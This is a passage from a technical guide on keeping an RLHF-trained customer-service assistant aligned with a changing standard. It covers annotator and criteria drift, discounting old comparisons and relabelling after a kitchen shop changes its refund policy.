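Written instructions suit any rule that fits in a sentence or two, such as "Use at most three sentences unless the customer asks for more detail." The team can change them in a minute and use different ones for billing and technical questions. Comparing answers with and without the instruction on 300 questions would cost about $1,000, far less than a training set would. If the assistant follows the rule nearly every time, the team has no reason to train the assistant on it.

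Staff can often show what they want more easily than they can describe it. In those cases, putting a few good answers in the prompt may be enough. In the five-country project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues put ten prompts, each with its preferred answer, into the model's instructions. This steered the model noticeably better when the examples came from the more varied sets of answers. If a few examples in the prompt don't work, supervised fine-tuning on a larger set is still simpler than RLHF.

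The team can then reserve RLHF for qualities nobody can write down, such as the right amount of sympathy, if customers mostly agree about them. If the transfer test shows that billing and technical customers agree about sympathy but not length, the team can train the reward model on pairs of answers of similar length and use the buttons to control length.

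## When the standard changes over time

A reward model learns from choices people have already made, so it always reflects a past standard. If the kitchen shop changes its idea of a good answer, some old comparisons become wrong, and the data doesn't show which ones. The right fix depends on what changed.

| What changes | Example at the shop | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgment | After ten weeks, annotators no longer notice padding | Retrain or rest them, and check the labels from those weeks |
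| The written policy | Damaged goods now earn a replacement, not a refund | Relabel the comparisons that depend on the old rule |
| Customers' expectations | Customers who were happy with a return link now expect the assistant to book the courier | Collect comparisons that include better answers |
| The team's own criteria | After reading 200 answers, the team finds that it dislikes being thanked for a "great question" | Rewrite the guidelines and judge earlier answers again |

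The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "annotator drift" for labels that change over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. AI judges can also drift overnight when a provider updates the model. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), Pinterest describes keeping its AI labellers on a fixed version where it can and testing every update against examples with trusted labels.

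Rising expectations do the least damage to old comparisons. An answer with a return link is still better than one without, even if customers want more than either offers, so most of those labels stay correct. But the data lacks the better answers customers now expect.

### Criteria that change as people read

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models decide what counted as a good output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants graded its outputs as good or bad, and a tool looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

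Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift". Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. To stay consistent with their earlier grades, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, and a repeat test would have counted this as a success.

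Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a different model would produce different outputs. RLHF changes the outputs on purpose, so the shop should expect new criteria after each round of training. It can treat its guidelines as settled for now once a pilot produces no new rules. When a later round produces a new rule, the team has to judge earlier answers again by that rule.

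### People who choose differently a few days later

Some of the best evidence on how people's choices change comes from outside language-model training. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single available kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past alcohol use. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. Six comparisons came back twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

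On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The shop's pilot estimate, that one choice in nine goes against an annotator's usual view, falls within this range.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models. 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were unstable on only one.

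Preference models predicted the unstable group's choices less accurately than the stable group's. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when one GPT-2 model learned from everyone, though this shared model was less accurate for every group. For the unstable group, errors also increased with the number of choices between the training data and the choice being predicted. This increase was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth.

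Part of the gap between the groups is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. Random answers also make a model fitted to 60 choices unreliable, so a careless person can seem to have changed their reasoning between sessions. The growth in errors over time is stronger evidence of real change, since steady carelessness would make early and late predictions equally inaccurate.

The participants' task was similar to an annotator's, and one of the prediction methods used the Bradley-Terry formula. The study is therefore good evidence that choices can shift within days, and that a preference model can become outdated as a result. It doesn't show how quickly the shop's own reward model will become outdated, because the participants were laypeople facing moral dilemmas without guidelines or training, and the researchers didn't train a language model to act on the preferences. An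 annotator who checks a deadline against a written policy should choose more consistently. Pooling many annotators' choices also evens out some of the inconsistency in each person's choices.

### Reconsideration or noise

Suppose Tom, one of the shop's annotators, preferred the warmer of two answers about a kettle in March but prefers the shorter one in April. He may have made a mistake, he may be tired, or he may have decided that warmth matters less than he thought.

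More repeats can rule out a slip. If Tom goes against his usual view one time in nine, he would choose the shorter answer four times in a row by accident only about once in 6,600. But repeats can't distinguish fatigue from a change of mind, because an annotator who has stopped reading for tone makes the same choices as one who has decided to ignore it. Keswani and colleagues faced this problem with their most stable participants, who relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. These participants may have been saving effort or may have worked out what they cared about, and no analysis of their choices alone can show which.

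The team needs other information, which it can get by showing Tom both of his choices and asking which he stands by and why. It can also record his working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists earlier content, time on task, breaks and workload among the things that may affect a label. If Tom's preference for short answers disappears after a weekend off, it probably came from tiredness.

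The kidney study is about whose preference an AI should follow when a person's own view changes. The shop's standard is its guidelines, so Tom's change of mind counts only if it leads the team to revise them for everybody.

### Asking again after people have used the answer

People have a particularly good reason to change their judgment of advice when they find out how it worked. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when an email on the same subject arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

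Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, and in 32 of those 40 it fell. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy until a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another found a recipe confusing to follow and the meal smaller than expected. Neither could have known about these problems when the answer first appeared.

The study is too small to establish how often this happens. The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities, and if the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in five. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. A matching email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice.

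Later judgments could still help the shop catch wrong deadlines, but they take time. If the rules change every 13 weeks and a judgment takes six weeks to arrive, only judgments on conversations from the first seven weeks will arrive before the rules change again. The shop could use later judgments mainly to check its ordinary labels. It might ask 200 customers to rate an answer when they receive it and again after their return is complete. If the ratings for one kind of answer fall sharply in between, annotators should examine that kind more closely.

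### Giving old comparisons less weight

When a standard moves gradually, the team can keep its old comparisons but count them for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, did this with DPO. Their version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss for each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the period in which someone made the comparison, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest completed period have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 periods. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The same weights also work in a reward model's loss.

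The researchers prove a limit on how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall short of the best policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most on the order of

d · √B · n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that determine the policy's choices, B is a cap on the total drift, and n is the number of comparisons. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times under the usual guarantee for a fixed standard. The proof also assumes that the team knows B, that every period has some data, and that the policy has a simple log-linear form, which a full language model doesn't.

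The guarantee is useful when the standard changes and then settles. If the standard keeps drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, so the limit rises with more data instead of falling.

The experiments used a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and simulated the drift. In one experiment, a public reward model labelled the older comparisons and a different one labelled the newer ones. When the two disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, non-stationary DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 points more accurately than ordinary DPO. In another experiment, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, while ordinary methods scored around 55%. When nothing drifted, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO.

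These figures measure how well the model ranks pairs of answers, not how good its own answers are. In some experiments, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a team facing gradual drift wouldn't know. But in a small synthetic test, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough choice may be enough.

### How discounting limits the useful data

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 comparisons a week and multiplies the weight of every comparison by g each week. This week's have weight 1, last week's g, those from the week before g², and so on. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would carry as much information:

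(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000 × (1 + g) / (1 − g)

This is 19,000 at g = 0.9 and 3,000 at g = 0.5. These are upper limits, no matter how many years of data the shop has. The table also multiplies them by 0.6 to allow for the slips measured in the pilot.

| Weekly weight g | Effective comparisons | After allowing for slips | Average age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1 week |
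| 0.8 | 9,000 | 5,400 | 4 weeks |
| 0.9 | 19,000 | 11,400 | 9 weeks |
| 0.95 | 39,000 | 23,400 | 19 weeks |

A fast-changing standard therefore limits how much the shop can ever learn from past labels. If the standard changes fast enough that g must be 0.5, the shop has the equivalent of 1,800 clean comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 at which reward models began to learn in one experiment. A higher g gives the shop more data, but the data reflects what people wanted two or four months ago.

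The only other remedy is to collect comparisons faster. The shop's target was the equivalent of 5,000 clean comparisons. To maintain that at g = 0.9, it needs about 440 new comparisons a week, which cost roughly $1,500. At g = 0.5, it needs about 2,800 a week, which cost $9,300. A team that can't afford this should put the fast-changing part of its standard into written instructions.

### Forgetting only what has changed

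Discounting by age reduces the weight of old comparisons about tone as much as old ones about refunds, even if only the refund rules have changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a more selective system, which chooses which of several models' answers to show a user and learns from the user's rating. It tracks the uncertainty in its estimates of how different features of an answer affect the rating. When a rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, the system raises the uncertainty for that answer's features and leaves the rest unchanged. This is useful because a user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones.

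The researchers tested PEARL on ratings of 21 models by 1,500 people, and simulated drift by reversing some people's ratings. When half the people's ratings were reversed, PEARL's average reward was 64.1 out of 100. A simple system that always showed the answer with the highest predicted rating got 60.1, and the best system that learned only from a window of recent data got 56.0. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.3 points below the simple system, a difference that could be due to chance.

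The simulation reversed everything a person liked, whereas PEARL is meant for partial changes. PEARL's lead at this level of drift also emerged only over repeated passes through the data. After one pass, the lead was 0.4 points, which could have been chance, and a live shop can't ask the same customer the same question ten times. PEARL also leaves the language models unchanged. For RLHF, it is at most a reason to discount comparisons by topic. The shop could use 0.8 for comparisons about refunds and keep those about tone at full weight.

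### A routine for noticing change

The shop needs a way to detect unannounced changes in the standard. It can set aside 400 comparisons that cover its main topics and have the same annotators judge them again every month without seeing their earlier choices. Each round costs about $1,330.

Some labels will flip between rounds even if nothing has changed. The team can measure that rate by running two rounds close together (see "Defining "better" and testing whether annotators can apply it"). If the rate is 20% and each measurement uses 400 comparisons, chance alone would raise it to 26% or more about once in 60 checks, so 26% is a reasonable alarm threshold.

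The flip rate also gives an estimate of how many comparisons have really reversed. An unchanged comparison flips 20% of the time, and one whose better answer has changed flips 80% of the time. If a share q has reversed, the expected rate is

0.2 + 0.6q

A rate of 26% therefore suggests that about 10% of the comparisons have reversed. The team should also calculate the rate for each topic and check which answers the flips favour. Slips happen in both directions, so if 30 out of 34 flips favour the shorter answer, something has changed. To find out whether the annotators have drifted, the team can give the same comparisons to a few people newly trained on the guidelines. If the newcomers agree with the old labels, those labels are probably still right.

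The team then chooses among three responses:

- Relabel if it knows what changed and can find the comparisons affected. Having people relabel everything costs as much as new comparisons and produces labels for an older assistant's answers.
- Discount if the change is gradual and has no clear boundary. The team can train reward models with g at 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and keep the one that best predicts the latest two weeks of comparisons, which it leaves out of training.
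- Start again on any topic where more than about 30% of comparisons have reversed. By the formula for noisy labels, an old comparison is then worth less than a sixth of a correct one. Even that is generous, because reversals follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

### A new refund rule at the kitchen shop

Suppose the shop decides that it will now replace damaged goods and give a refund only if the item is out of stock. Misstating the new policy to customers could be expensive. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) mentions that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement-fare policy.

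The shop has 20,000 comparisons from the past 20 weeks, and 1,200 of them concern damaged goods. In 600 of these, both answers promise a refund, which is now wrong, so the choice depends on the later criteria and the old label is usually still correct. In another 100, both answers offer a replacement, and the label is still correct. In the other 500, an answer promising a refund beat one offering a replacement, so those labels are now backwards.

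These 500 are only 2.5% of the data. They would raise the flip rate in the monthly test from 20% to 21.5%, far below the alarm threshold, and customers with broken kettles would keep getting the wrong answer. The team therefore has to act on the date the policy changes rather than wait for the alarm.

If 25 of each week's 1,000 new comparisons set a refund against a replacement, the options compare as follows:

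| Method | Time until the new rule has as much weight as the old | Effective comparisons at the time of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all comparisons at full weight | 20 weeks | 20,000 |
| Discount with g = 0.9 | 6 weeks | 14,900 |
| Discount with g = 0.5 | 1 week | 3,000 |
| Relabel the 500 | None | 20,000 |

Relabelling is the best option here. An AI judge given the new policy can relabel all 1,200 comparisons for about $12. The shop's staff can then check the 500 reversals and 100 of the others for about $2,000. There is some evidence that machine relabelling works when the rules are explicit. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabelled Anthropic's comparisons according to safety rules, and in most cases the resulting reward models did better on a safety benchmark than those trained on the original human labels. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for checking advertisements,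 uses a model to challenge old labels that conflict with a new policy.

The new labels should replace the old ones completely. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) blends the old and new scores of stored examples and gives the old score more weight when the two disagree. This protects against a faulty update, but it would preserve the refund rule in the cases where the shop wants to remove it.

The test data has to change as well. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), experts first relabel a fixed set of examples under the new policy and record which labels changed. Pinterest then evaluates its systems only against the new labels. Only about ten of the shop's 400 test comparisons reverse, so the shop should add 100 new questions about damaged goods. It also has to correct the staff-written answers it used for supervised fine-tuning, or the assistant will start the next round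 with a strong habit of promising refunds.

The shop could make the next policy change easier by including the current returns policy in every prompt to both the assistant and the reward model. A comparison made under the old policy then remains a correct example of how to apply that policy. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested a safety model that receives the written rules with each request. After a rule update, the model performed about equally well on requests covered by the original rules and on those covered by the new ones. The prompt needs the rules themselves. When Son and colleagues added only the time period to each prompt, ordinary DPO barely improved. The prompt should also include the purchase date if customers who bought their kettle before the change keep their right to a refund.

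Before release, the team can compare the old and new assistants on the same stored questions. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering or handing over to a person. The shop could count refunds, replacements and handovers. About 6% of its questions concern damaged goods, so if 15% of outcomes change, the update has affected answers to other questions, and staff should read them. The measure can't detect a wrong deadline in an answer that still offers a replacement, so the shop also has to run its automatic deadline check.
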